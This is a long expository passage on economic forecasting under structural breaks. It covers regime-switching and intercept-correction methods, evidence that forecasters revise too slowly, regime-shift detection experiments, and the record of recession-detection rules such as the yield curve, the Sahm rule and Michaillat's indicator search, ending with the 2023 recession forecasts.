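Estimation windows can also be a poor response to changes outside the model. *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2008) studies a model that remains correct while the relationship between its predictors changes. If two predictors have always moved together, the data can't show how much each one matters separately. This does no harm while they keep moving together, but when they separate, the forecast depends on two badly estimated effects.

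In their example with 50 past observations, this adds about ten times the noise variance to the first forecast after the change. Re-estimating the model with a single new observation cuts the extra error to less than the noise variance, because the two predictors move apart in that observation. Here the forecaster benefits from adding new data quickly and doesn't need to discard old data. In their simulations, short windows did particularly badly when the predictors had become more closely related instead of less.

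### Modelling the break

The remedies so far do not use information about what caused the break or what will follow it. A forecaster who has such information can try to model the break itself. Regime-switching models do this by letting the series switch between states, such as expansion and recession, each with its own average. They estimate the probability of each state from the latest data and weight the forecasts for each state by these probabilities.

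Suppose such a model is given the two possible averages, 10 and 13, and the 2% chance of switching between them in any period. The series then moves to 13, and each forecast from the old state is 1.5 too low, which is the average error in the example. After one such error, the model's probability for the new state is only 6%. It rises to 20% after two errors, 46% after three and 72% after four. The model responds slowly because a single error of that size is quite common in calm times. But it loses little accuracy in calm times, because it gives the other state little weight until there have been several errors in the same direction.

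This works only if the new state resembles one the forecaster has allowed for. Recessions recur, which may be why a model of this kind beat an autoregression in US recessions. Britain had never had interest-bearing checking accounts on this scale before 1984, so forecasters had no earlier regime from which to learn what would happen to M1.

Castle, Fawcett and Hendry modelled the M1 break by using what economists knew about its cause. They multiplied the interest rate on checking accounts by a weight that rose from 0 to 1 as people learned about the new accounts, then subtracted the result from the market interest rate. In the full data, the weight reached about 0.6 within four quarters and was close to 1 after eight. A forecaster at the time would have got very unrealistic estimates at first, with only three observations to estimate the two unknown numbers that determine the weight. By the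 second quarter of 1985, within a year of the break, the estimates were realistic. The typical error of the forecasts for the next eight quarters then fell by 55%.

Simple intercept correction improved the forecasts sooner, but the learning model overtook it after three quarters. That order is plausible, because a correction can start working after one error, while a model of the break needs enough data to estimate its shape. Hindsight also helped the learning model, since economists had studied this episode for years and already knew that a gradual learning curve fitted it.

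They also calculated forecast errors for a simplified gradual break. For the first forecast after the break began, the corrected model had a mean squared error of 0.042, against 0.118 for a model that ignored the break, even though the correction doubled the noise variance from 0.01 to 0.02. The break in this example starts at 1.8 standard deviations of the noise and keeps growing, which favours any method that reacts to it.

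### A better fit and worse forecasts

Describing a past break accurately doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Castle, Doornik and Hendry fitted a first-order autoregression, the model used in the derivation above, to monthly British output from January 2019 to December 2020, a period that includes the largest fall on record, during the pandemic. The model fitted very badly, but its one-month forecasts for January 2021 to June 2022 were good.

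They then added seven variables, selected by an automatic procedure under a strict significance test, to account for sudden jumps. The fit became excellent, with a typical error of about 0.2%, but the forecasts became far worse than those of the simple model.

The simple model succeeds because its error, (1 − r)d, is small when r is near 1. When a forecaster estimates an autoregression across a shift without allowing for it, the estimate of r moves towards 1, because the series stays at its new level instead of returning to the old average. The error then nearly vanishes, and the model, though it fits badly, behaves almost like the no-change forecast.

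Accounting for the jumps removed this protection. It also treated lockdowns as shifts in the level of output, when they may have changed how output moved from month to month. The proposed test for such changes first finds the dates of the jumps, then lets r change at the same dates and keeps the significant changes. This can reportedly improve forecasts markedly after an induced shift.

### Which breaks are worth the trouble?

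In the example series, ignoring a small shift gives better forecasts in the long run. The no-change forecast beats the old model only if the shift is larger than the usual standard deviation of the series, which is 1.15 when r is 0.5. Correcting by the last error helps only if the shift is larger than 2, and correcting by the average of the last four errors helps only if it is larger than 1. A shift of 0.5 raises the old model's mean squared error from 1 to only 1.06. Except for the 20-error correction and the average of the two forecasts, every other method in the table would do much worse.

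Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, turned this trade-off into a statistical test of whether allowing for a break would improve the forecasts, whereas ordinary tests check only whether a break occurred. They applied it to many macroeconomic series and found that breaks that matter for forecasting are much rarer than the ordinary tests indicate. An earlier summary of this work, *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), describes the breaks worth modelling as very large.

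Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) are more positive about modelling breaks. They compared several kinds of break models with rolling windows on 60 quarterly and monthly series. In the vast majority of the series, breaks were present and important for forecasting. Formal models of the break process forecast well in many cases and simple rolling windows did in many others, but no method was consistently best. The two studies may differ partly because a break can matter for forecasts even when there are too few data for modelling it to improve them.

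A forecaster also can't tell whether a model has stopped working just by searching for breaks. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, notes that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its accuracy to change. In the example, the average shifts permanently, but the no-change forecast soon returns to its old accuracy. If the noise doubles instead, every method does worse even though m and r stay the same. Rossi recommends testing forecast accuracy directly and tracking it over time, because a single average of accuracy can hide changes.

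Casini shows that such an average can easily hide a short failure. If the old model's mean squared error is 1.00 in ninety periods and 3.25 in another ten, its average error over all hundred is only 1.23, and a test that compares the whole forecasting period with the past might miss the failure. Casini's test instead measures the largest change in error between short neighbouring blocks of time. It is more sensitive to brief failures, especially near the end of the data, where a forecaster deciding whether to abandon a model most needs to detect them.

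## Why do people revise their forecasts too slowly?

After a break, a statistical model can make the same error for years because its formula pulls every forecast back to an old average. Economists can see the break and override the formula, but their forecasts for recession years also approach the actual outcome in stages. In An and colleagues' sample of 153 recessions, the consensus forecast fell by 1.0 points between April and October of the year before, by 2.8 points over the winter, and by 1.6 points between April and October of the recession year. Each cut may have been a sensible response to new bad news, or forecasters may have known enough to cut earlier and held back.

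### One revision should not predict the next

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to tell these cases apart in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1985), which appeared in a journal in 1987. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 3% next year but already suspects that the figure will have to come down to 2%. Then the forecast should be 2% now. A forecast that uses all available information already includes every change the forecaster can foresee, so only news can move it, and news is on average neither good nor bad. In the regression

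later revision = a + b × earlier revision

b should therefore be zero. A positive b means that forecasters absorb news in instalments, which economists call information rigidity. Nordhaus's own conclusion, which An and colleagues quote, was that "people tend to smooth their forecasts too much."

An and colleagues ran this regression on 1,306 country-years, using the revision from October to April to predict the one from April to October. For the consensus, b was 0.35, so after a one-point cut over the winter, the consensus typically fell by about another third of a point by autumn. It was higher for emerging economies (0.38) than for advanced ones (0.29). The IMF's forecasts were less rigid, with a b of 0.21.

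They then let the relationship differ in recession years, with D equal to 1 in those years and 0 otherwise:

later revision = 0.15 + 0.35 × earlier revision − D × (1.59 + 0.26 × earlier revision)

In recession years b falls to 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and An and colleagues conclude that rigidity disappears in recessions. But D depends on the outcome, so the equation has the same weakness as any study that selects recessions after the fact. Loungani and Tamirisa studied 78 economies and found that revisions in one direction tended to be followed by more in the same direction, even in recessions and recoveries.

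The estimate for all years implies, roughly, that if forecasters had allowed for rigidity in April of the recession year, they would have cut their forecasts by about another 0.9 points, when their average error was 2.0. Allowing for it the previous October would have lowered forecasts by only about 0.3 points, when the average error was 4.8. So rigidity may explain a good part of the error once a recession has begun, but very little of the failure to predict it.

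### A slow average of rational forecasters

The consensus can fail Nordhaus's test even if every forecaster passes it. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2010 working paper, final version 2015) explains how.

Suppose next year's growth will be 2 points lower than everyone assumed. Each of 100 forecasters sees a different signal of this, with noise as large as the usual uncertainty about growth, so each should give the signal half weight. A forecaster whose signal is −2 therefore cuts by 1 point and has no reason to expect a further cut, because on average half of such a signal is noise. But the noise cancels out across the 100 forecasters, so the average signal is −2 while the average cut is only 1 point. As each forecaster sees a second and third signal, the average cut grows to 1.33 and then 1.5 points. Someone watching the consensus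 could therefore have predicted the direction of its revisions, even though no forecaster could have predicted the direction of their own.

In a related model, some forecasters simply don't update every quarter. Both models lead to the same equation. If G is the weight the consensus gives to new information, then

outcome − consensus = (1 − G)/G × latest revision + unpredictable error

Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated the slope at 1.23 for year-ahead US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010. This implies a G of 0.45, so new information got less than half the weight it would have had if everyone had been fully informed. When they pooled several variables and horizons, the weight was 60% to 70%.

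Rigidity also changed with the state of the economy. It fell during the volatile 1970s and early 1980s and rose in the calmer period that followed. It dropped substantially a few quarters into a recession, and it was small after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which every forecaster noticed at once. If this pattern is general, forecasters pay least attention just before a long expansion ends. Still, slow revision seems to have only a modest effect on accuracy. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite a calculation that correcting the consensus for its slowness would have reduced its mean squared error between 2007 and 2009 by about 5%.

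In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues tested whether individual forecasters are rational. They ran the same regression on the consensus and on individual forecasts for 22 series. A positive slope means that forecasters revised too little, and a negative slope means that they revised too much. The table shows some of the results from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

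| Series | Slope for the consensus | Slope for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 0.44 | −0.15 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Consumer prices | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.82 | 0.34 |

Bordalo and colleagues found that the consensus forecast moved too little in 17 of the 22 series, while individual forecasters revised too much in 14. They estimate that individuals react to their own news about 50% more strongly than they should, but the consensus still lags because forecasters don't react to news that only others have seen. Few forecasters left their forecasts unchanged from one quarter to the next (2% for GDP), so infrequent updating is an unlikely cause of the lag.

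Errors in recording forecasts could produce the same negative slopes, although Bordalo and colleagues got similar results when they used different horizons for the revision and the error. The economist Jeff Fuhrer reached the opposite conclusion about individuals after analyzing three surveys of professionals and consumers. Respondents clearly underreacted to new information and seemed to anchor on the long-run average or another salient number. The two studies agree that individuals revise their unemployment forecasts too slowly, and unemployment may matter most for recessions.

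### Late data, sluggish models and anchors

Statisticians publish official figures late and then revise them. This helps explain why economists miss recessions, but it can't by itself explain why one forecast revision predicts the next. An efficient forecaster with old data makes larger errors, but corrects them fully as soon as new data arrive. Late data cause rigidity only if forecasters have different information, as in the example of the 100 forecasters, or fail to allow for the usual pattern of data revisions. The higher rigidity in emerging economies, where data are often poorer, fits the first possibility.

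Models that can't generate large swings produce strings of revisions in the same direction. In the last section's example, a series settles at 13 while the old model still assumes an average of 10 and expects half of any gap to close each period. Its forecast for a given date is 10.4 three periods ahead, 10.8 two periods ahead and 11.5 one period ahead. Every revision is upward, even though nobody is reluctant to change their mind. Economists who rely on such models would start near the long-run average and underestimate both booms and recessions, as the consensus did. But a careful forecaster with little information would do the same, so we can't tell from this pattern whether the cause is a poor model or a lack of information.

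People may also anchor on their own last forecast and adjust it too little. Survey data are a weak test of this, because researchers can't see what information each forecaster had.

### The cost of standing alone

A forecaster who calls a recession that never comes may lose more than one who misses a recession along with everyone else. Clients may also distrust an economist whose forecast changes every month. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) found that forecasters' adjustments were consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes. It also found possible signs that forecasters move towards the consensus.

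Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that this motive is hard to detect. Suppose a forecaster knows the best forecast but also pays a penalty for changing the published one, and so minimises

(outcome − forecast)² + α × (forecast − previous forecast)²

The forecaster's average error is then α times the latest revision, so the slope of 1.23 could result from a fear of looking inconsistent just as easily as from a lack of information.

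Coibion and Gorodnichenko compared groups with different reasons to protect a reputation. In the Livingston survey, a twice-yearly US poll of economists, academics revised their forecasts faster than economists at commercial banks. They count this against the reputation explanation, because academics make their forecasts for the public and so should have more reason to protect a reputation. This is weak evidence, since a bank economist may have more to lose than a professor. The inflation expectations of consumers and financial markets are better evidence, because consumers answer anonymously and traders have money at stake. Both groups were also slow to revise. Consumers were estimated to be faster than professionals and markets slower, though the estimate for markets was imprecise.

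Bordalo and colleagues use data from both the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which keeps its participants anonymous, and the Blue Chip survey, which publishes their names. If forecasters were afraid to stand out, the Blue Chip consensus should adjust much more slowly. For the three-month Treasury rate, the slopes were 0.60 in the anonymous survey and 0.64 in the named one. For GDP they were 0.44 and 0.57, but the Blue Chip data start three decades later.

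Forecasters miss booms as well as recessions, which is evidence against the idea that they revise slowly to please clients or to avoid blame for a false recession warning. It isn't evidence against a fear of being far from the consensus, because a forecast of 7% growth stands out as much as a forecast of −3%. Bordalo and colleagues add that forecasters' errors average roughly zero for most variables, which wouldn't happen if they feared one kind of error more than the other.

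A rational forecaster who learns the consensus should usually move towards it, because the average combines many people's information, so following it isn't necessarily cowardice. Incentives can also push forecasters away from the consensus. Bordalo and colleagues cite a theory that contests with a single winner encourage forecasters to exaggerate what only they know.

### Detecting a switch in the laboratory

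In a laboratory, researchers know what each person has seen and what the best response would be. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) showed participants a series of red and blue balls, drawn one at a time by a computer from one of two bins. The red bin held mostly red balls and the blue bin mostly blue ones. Every sequence started with the red bin. Before each draw, the computer had a fixed probability q of switching permanently to the blue bin. After each ball, participants stated the probability that the switch had happened.

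The best answer depends on q and on the diagnosticity d, which measures how clearly a ball identifies its bin. With 90% red balls in one bin and 10% in the other, d is 9. With 60% and 40%, it is 1.5. If the odds of a switch are O before a blue ball, Bayes' rule gives the odds after it as

d × (O + q) / (1 − q)

The formula multiplies by d for a blue ball and divides by d for a red one. If a sequence starts with two blue balls, the probability that a switch has happened is 96% when d is 9 and q is 20%, but 7% when d is 1.5 and q is 2%.

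The first experiment had 40 participants, who each saw 18 sequences of 10 balls and earned up to 10 cents per answer for accuracy. Its 12 settings combined three levels of signal clarity (d values of 1.5, 3 and 9) with four rates of change (q values of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%), and participants always knew both numbers. They typically raised their estimate by 8 points after a blue ball, when Bayes' rule called for 16. They raised it by 12 points instead of 23 when signals were clearest and change was most likely, and by 2 instead of 6 when signals were noisiest and change was least likely. Massey and Wu use the term system neglect for this tendency to react mainly to the signals and too little to how reliable they are or how often change happens.

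People may have avoided extreme answers, which would make them look too cautious wherever the right answer is close to 100%. A second experiment, with 32 participants, tested this using only sequences where the right answer was about 40%, 50% or 60%. Participants still overestimated the chance of a switch when signals were noisy and change was rare, and underestimated it when signals were clear and change was common.

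In the third experiment, 50 people guessed the colour of the next ball. They were right 64% of the time, against 69% for the best strategy, and changed their guesses 42% more often than they should have. When they first guessed blue, the true probability that a switch had happened averaged only 11% in the noisiest, most stable setting and 90% in the clearest, least stable one. The 90% figure overstates their delay, because a single blue ball in that setting raises the probability from about 20% or less to roughly 75%, so even a perfect player would never have first guessed blue at exactly 50%.

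Massey and Wu suggest that anchoring explains why people were generally too slow to revise in the first experiment, where they stated probabilities, and too quick in the third, where they chose red or blue. People can raise a probability slightly from their last estimate, but with two colors they can only keep their choice or switch.

### Replications and an objection

Other researchers have found the same pattern with continuous signals and in pricing decisions. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* reports it in 30 people who had their brains scanned during the task. A reviewer of that study objected that system neglect isn't the only possible cause. If people confuse the settings and drift towards the experiment's average q and d, they will overestimate the chance of rare changes and underestimate the chance of common ones, which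 would produce much the same pattern.

In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) partly answered this by keeping each of 240 students in one setting for all 20 sequences, so there was no range of settings to average. The pattern was weaker than in 2005 but appeared in 43 of 48 comparisons between settings. In the final four sequences, 40 of the 48 comparisons were still in the predicted direction. Participants learned the true answer after every sequence, yet practice helped only modestly and mostly where signals were clear.

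These experiments don't directly explain why economists are slow. Post-war US expansions have lasted 64 months on average, so the chance that one ends in any given month is about 1 in 64, and a single month's data are noisy. In the laboratory, people overreact when change is this rare and the data are noisy. This fits Bordalo and colleagues' finding that individual forecasters overreact to news about GDP, but it doesn't explain why the consensus lags. Underreaction becomes more likely once a crisis has made a recession probable and the signs are clear. Real forecasters also have to estimate how likely change is, whereas the participants were told.

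### Small steps at a turning point

Superforecasters, people selected for exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments, tend to change their probabilities often and by small amounts. Whether this helps at a turning point depends on how clear the news is. Suppose an expansion has a 1 in 64 chance of ending each month, and several bad months arrive in a row. The table applies Bayes' rule to two cases, in which a bad month is 1.5 times or three times as likely in a recession as in an expansion. The last column shows the probabilities of a forecaster who adds five percentage points after each bad month.

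| Bad months in a row | Recession probability, noisy signals (1.5 times) | Recession probability, clearer signals (3 times) | Five-point steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 39% | 15% |
| 4 | 17% | 66% | 20% |
| 5 | 25% | 86% | 25% |

A forecaster who revises in five-point steps is never more than about five points off when signals are noisy, but with clearer signals the forecaster is at 20% when the right answer is 66%.

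Li and colleagues found a similar difference in their experiment. The fixed step per blue ball that came closest to Bayes' rule was 5 points in the noisiest, most stable setting and 58 points in the clearest, least stable one. In the noisy, stable setting, a participant who went up 30 points after each blue ball and down 20 after each red one would have earned $10.78 over the experiment, compared with $15.03 with the best small steps. When signals were clear, a wide range of fairly large steps earned almost the same amount.

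Small revisions therefore suit most months of an expansion, when most alarming news is not followed by a recession. They make forecasts worse if the forecaster keeps to them after the evidence has become clear. A superforecaster's average tournament score is a poor measure of this mistake, because few of the questions involve turning points. Nordhaus's test is more useful, since a forecaster whose small revisions keep going in the same direction, on question after question, should have been making larger ones.

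## Can a recession be predicted, or only recognised once it has begun?

Economists who forecast growth miss most recessions a year ahead, and their slowness to revise forecasts explains only part of the failure. Researchers have therefore looked for formulas that turn a few published figures into a recession warning. The best of these identify a recession within a few months of its start, usually before the NBER's dating committee announces it. The formulas are much worse at predicting recessions, and many of the best-known ones gave false alarms in 2022–2024.

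### What a warning is worth

Suppose that 12% of years are recession years, as in An and colleagues' sample, and that a signal gives a warning before 80% of them. It also gives a warning before 20% of the other years, which is its false-alarm rate. The chance of a recession after a warning is then

(0.12 × 0.80) / (0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.20) = 0.096 / 0.272 = 35%

In 100 years, the signal catches about 10 of the 12 recessions but raises about 18 false alarms. The next table shows how these counts change with the two rates.

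| Recessions caught | False-alarm rate | Chance of recession after a warning | Chance after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 35% | 3% |
| 100% | 20% | 41% | 0% |
| 80% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| 80% | 5% | 69% | 3% |

Halving the false-alarm rate improves a warning's reliability more than catching every recession does, because years without a recession are much more common than years with one. Even a 35% risk of recession is almost three times the usual risk, and it justifies preparing if missing a recession would cost more than about 1.8 times as much as a false alarm.

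A forecaster can also wait for two signals to agree. If each has the rates in the first row and their errors are unrelated, the chance of a recession after both give a warning is 69%. If the second signal always repeats the first, the chance is 35%, the same as with one signal.

### The yield curve

The yield curve compares the interest rates on short-term and long-term government bonds. Long-term rates are usually higher, but investors accept a lower rate on long-term bonds when they expect the central bank to cut rates, as it does in recessions. Long-term rates can then fall below short-term ones, which is called an inversion. The simplest rule is to treat any inversion as a warning of recession.

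A probability model uses the size of the gap as well. With a spread s (the long-term rate minus the short-term rate, in percentage points), a logistic regression gives the probability of a recession some months later as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·s)))

and chooses a and b to fit past recessions as well as possible. If both are −1, to take made-up values, the probability is 5% at a spread of 2, 27% at zero and 73% at −2.

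Ryan Boyle, an economist at the bank Northern Trust, says an inverted yield curve preceded every postwar US recession (quoted in Clifford, 2024, *How were so many economists wrong on whether we'd have a recession?*). But the United States has had only eight recessions since the early 1960s. A signal that catches 80% of recessions has a 17% chance of catching eight in a row. Among ten unrelated signals of that quality, there is an 84% chance that at least one has a perfect record, and investors would watch that one.

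### Regime-switching models

Regime-switching models can also signal a recession, because they update its probability with each new figure. James Hamilton, the economist who developed the method, publishes such an index based on GDP. A single quarter's GDP is weak evidence, because output grew in 19 of 45 recession quarters, according to Econbrowser, the blog that carries the index.

Output fell in 58% of recession quarters. If it also falls in 5% of expansion quarters, and an expansion has a 5% chance of ending each quarter, then the probability of a recession is 38% after one quarter of falling output. After a second it is 89%, ignoring the chance that the recession ended in between. Official GDP figures appear about a month after the quarter ends, so for a recession that begins in January, the estimated probability would reach 38% in late April and 89% in late July.

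### Unemployment rules

Statisticians publish unemployment figures monthly and revise them very little. The best-known unemployment rule, from the economist Claudia Sahm, signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. If that low was 3.6% and the latest three monthly rates are 3.9%, 4.1% and 4.3%, the average is 4.1% and the rule signals a recession.

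The Michez rule, which Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez proposed in 2025, uses the vacancy rate (open jobs relative to the labour force) as well as the unemployment rate. It measures how far unemployment has risen from its recent low and how far vacancies have fallen from their recent high, and uses the smaller number. If unemployment is up 0.6 points but vacancies are down only 0.2, the indicator is 0.2. The two figures come from separate surveys, so a random error in one is unlikely to trigger the rule. On past US data, the Michez rule detected recessions an average of 1.2 months after they began, compared with 2.7 months for the Sahm rule.

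The Sahm rule works less well abroad. OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) tested it in 32 countries, with a separate threshold for each. It caught about two-thirds of recessions early, but about a third of its signals were false. The false-alarm rate as defined above, the share of non-recession periods with a warning, would be only about 5% if recessions made up 12% of all periods. The researchers chose the thresholds to perform well on the same data, so future recessions will probably be harder to catch.

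### How the signals performed in 2008

The Great Recession began in January 2008, and the committee announced it that December. Hamilton's *Calling recessions in real time* (2011) examined how automatic methods had performed during it, and Michaillat's *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2026) summarises the findings.

A yield-curve model by the economist Jonathan Wright gave a recession probability of 50% in April 2007, nine months before the recession began. That was a useful warning, but the probability then fell steadily to 0.1% on August 20, 2008, a few weeks before the worst of the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve had been cutting short-term rates since September 2007, which made the curve slope upwards again. The recession probability from a model that uses only current interest rates therefore falls around the time the recession begins.

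In August 2008, Edward Leamer published a paper arguing that the economy was not in a recession. His threshold rules, based on employment, industrial production and unemployment, did not signal one using data up to June. Two regime-switching models, one using GDP and the other using four monthly indicators, signalled the recession in January 2009, a month after the committee's announcement.

Hamilton gives two reasons why such methods do worse in use than in tests on past data: economic relationships change, and the data are revised. In January 2002 the published GDP figures gave no clear sign of the 2001 recession, but by the end of 2002 the revised figures showed output falling for three quarters in a row. Chalaux, Turner and Cassimon, in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds to Assess Recession Risks in OECD Countries*, found the same problem with data for 2008. The latest data show falling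 output in the first quarter of 2008 in seven more countries than the data available that June. Using the later data raised the estimated recession risk for those countries by 15 to 30 percentage points. Tests on revised data therefore use information that forecasters did not have at the time.

The committee announced the six recessions since 1980 an average of 6.3 months after the first month of each. It deliberately waits until it is sure, so a faster method requires less certainty and does not necessarily use better information.

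### Machine-learning classifiers

Machine-learning methods can search hundreds of series for useful combinations. Ng (2013), in *Boosting Recessions*, screened up to 1,500 predictors (132 series and their past values) and found that fewer than ten mattered. These predictors varied with how far ahead the forecast was and differed distinctly before and after the mid-1980s, so a model trained on the earlier period would have given weight to the wrong ones later.

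Chalaux and colleagues compared several methods of predicting recessions across 20 countries. Averages of many simple probability models did about as well as random forests, and every method did much better over the next four quarters than over the four after that. Measures of current activity, such as industrial production and unemployment, were the most useful predictors for the next quarter or two, while credit and house prices were the most useful further ahead.

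They also found that a random forest trained on all the countries together rarely gave a probability above 50%. It was among the best methods when they counted any probability above 15% as a warning, and the worst when they required 50%. A method can therefore rank risks well but rarely forecast that a recession is more likely than not.

Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, tried to make a model react more strongly to bad news. They converted each monthly value of 122 US series to 1 if it was unusually weak by that series' historical standards and 0 if not, then used a logistic regression to combine these signals into a recession probability. The idea is that the difference between normal and terrible job growth is much more useful for predicting recessions than the difference between good and very good growth.

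The comparison model used the original figures and gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Both models made their first forecast for January 1990, using data up to 1989, and the researchers re-estimated them every month until the end of 2024. The table gives the Brier scores for forecasts three months ahead.

| Months scored | At-risk model | Boosted trees on original data |
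|---|---|---|
| Recessions | 0.222 | 0.513 |
| Expansions | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| All | 0.049 | 0.062 |

The trees' forecasts were so cautious that they scored poorly in recessions, while the at-risk model was more sensitive and scored slightly worse in expansions as a result. Compared with the trees, the at-risk model lost 0.016 in an average expansion month and gained 0.291 in an average recession month, so it has the better overall score if recessions make up more than about 5% of months. They made up 36 of the 420 test months, or 8.6%. A model that simply gave higher recession probabilities would also do better in recessions and worse in expansions, but it would score better over all months only if the trees' probabilities had been too low.

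The result looks more modest against other baselines. Forecasting 8.6% every month would have scored 0.078, so the at-risk model has a skill of about 0.37 at three months relative to this baseline. A no-change forecast would have scored 0.052 if the forecaster always knew whether the economy was currently in recession. The model's three-month forecasts were about as accurate, which is an achievement because nobody can recognise turning points immediately.

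Twelve months ahead, the at-risk model scored 0.087, and the best variant Billakanti and Shin tried scored 0.086. Both are worse than the 0.078 scored by a constant forecast of 8.6%. That constant benefits from hindsight, but a constant 16%, the share of recession months from 1960 to 1989, would also have beaten both models, with a score of 0.084. The at-risk model still had some ability to rank months by risk a year ahead.

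### A thousand rules without an error

In his own study, Michaillat searches for the best way to detect recessions from unemployment and vacancies alone. He builds 95,832 indicators in the same general way as the Sahm and Michez rules, varying how much to smooth the data, how far back to look for the low or high, whether to measure changes in percentage points or percent, and how to combine the two series.

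Each indicator then gets two thresholds. The lower one is the highest level the indicator has reached without a recession. The upper one is the highest threshold that would have detected every past recession. The probability of recession is zero below the lower threshold and 100% above the upper one, and it rises in a straight line between them. With thresholds of 0.066 and 0.118, for example, a reading of 0.092 gives 50%. The probability does not fall until the indicator returns to zero.

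Michaillat kept only the indicators that detected all 15 recessions from April 1929 to December 2025 with no false alarms. These 1,028 indicators were about 1% of the total. None used unemployment alone, so no version of the Sahm rule in this search has a perfect record over the period.

All 1,028 rules fit the past perfectly, so that fit can't be used to choose among them. Michaillat compared 34 ways of choosing, such as picking the rule that gave the earliest warnings or the one with the widest gap between its thresholds. Michaillat tested each method by choosing a rule using only the data from before a particular episode, then scoring the rule on that episode. The best method on average was to pick the rule that had reached certainty soonest in past recessions.

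Michaillat then simulated this procedure from 1978 on, using only data from before each episode to choose the rule. The table shows when the chosen rule first gave a probability above zero and when it reached 100%.

| Recession began | Above zero | At 100% | Committee's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | February 1980 | June 1980 | June 1980 |
| August 1981 | November 1981 | June 1982 | January 1982 |
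| August 1990 | August 1990 | November 1990 | April 1991 |
| April 2001 | April 2001 | July 2001 | November 2001 |
| January 2008 | April 2008 | August 2008 | December 2008 |
| March 2020 | April 2020 | May 2020 | June 2020 |
| No recession | October 2023 | July 2024 | None |

The first warnings came 5.2 months before the committee's announcement on average, and the procedure missed no recessions. Some first warnings were faint, with a recession probability of 7% in February 1980 and 29% in August 1990. The rules reached certainty only 1.5 months before the announcement on average, and in 1982 they reached it five months after. No warning came before a recession had started, so the procedure recognises recessions but does not predict them.

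The simulation also benefits somewhat from hindsight, as Michaillat partly acknowledges. Researchers chose unemployment and vacancies as the data when they already knew how all six recessions had turned out. The vacancy series for 1951 to 2000 comes from a reconstruction published in 2010, so nobody could have run this exact procedure in 1980 or 1990.

The study's most useful result may be how quickly rules with perfect records fail. On data up to 1977, which included nine recessions, 5,797 rules made no errors. Only 1,974 of them remained perfect after the two recessions of the early 1980s. The next three recessions eliminated just 57 more, which would have made the survivors look very reliable. The pandemic recession then cut the number from 1,917 to 1,521, and the slowdown of 2023–2024 cut it to 1,028. More than four-fifths of the rules that were perfect in 1977 have since failed, including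 the one the procedure had used from 1995 on.

Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, show how easy it is to find rules that fit past recessions. They paired each of 4,356 GDP-based indicators with 2,500 thresholds, and 137,457 of the nearly 11 million combinations identified all 12 recessions from 1947 to 2021 without a false alarm. Many of these rules are nearly identical. The two they selected signal a recession about three months after it starts and gave no false alarm in 2022–2025.

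In Michaillat's tests of 34 methods, the seven that selected rules only for how early they gave warnings in past data took the last seven places. The rule with the earliest past warnings gave an average recession probability of 96% over 2023 and 2024. A rule reacts early because its threshold is low, and past data can't show how many future slowdowns will cross it.

The current rule gave a recession probability of zero from January to August 2026. It also gives zero for the 2023–2024 slowdown, but only because Michaillat's procedure raised the lower threshold from 0.35 to 0.47 points to exclude that episode. The upper threshold is 0.53 points, so the worst false alarm and the mildest recession are now only 0.06 points apart on this measure. The rule could easily misclassify the next slowdown.

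### The recession forecast for 2023

Initial estimates showed output falling in the first two quarters of 2022, which meets a popular definition of a recession. The committee, which uses broader evidence, did not declare one, and statisticians later revised one of those quarters to growth. The yield curve inverted in July 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly to reduce inflation.

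By the end of the year, most economists expected a recession. NAM's *Recession May Loom, Economists Say* reports a survey estimate of a 63% chance of one within 12 months, up from 49% in July. The average in a small Bankrate poll (2023) was 64%, and one participant was certain there would be a recession. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the average probability that output would fall in the next quarter was 47.2%, according to Yardeni QuickTakes. The 16 economists in the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* (2022) expected output to shrink at an annual rate of 1% in the second half of 2023.

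The Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) still forecast growth of 0.7% for 2023 as a whole. GlobeSt (2023) reported that a year later the same survey expected 2.4%. By that estimate, the earlier forecast was 1.7 points too low. Forecasts made before a recession usually miss by much more, and they are usually too high.

Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz (2023) write in *Economic pessimists' bet on a 2023 recession failed* that the consensus odds of a recession stayed at 65% for most of 2023, and that economists then put the odds at 50% for 2024. If no recession comes, a forecast of 65% has a Brier score of 0.42, compared with 0.01 for a forecast of 12%. But an event with a 65% probability should fail to happen about one time in three, so one year can't show that the forecasters misjudged the risk.

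Unemployment figures for July 2024 triggered the Sahm rule, and the recession probability from Michaillat's procedure reached 100% for the same month. Unemployment then stopped rising, and by October the Sahm rule no longer signalled a recession. The spread between ten-year and three-month rates, which had reached almost −2 percentage points, stayed negative until late 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Assessing Recession Risks with State-Level Data* (2026). U.S. Bank counts this as the spread's first false alarm since 1959.

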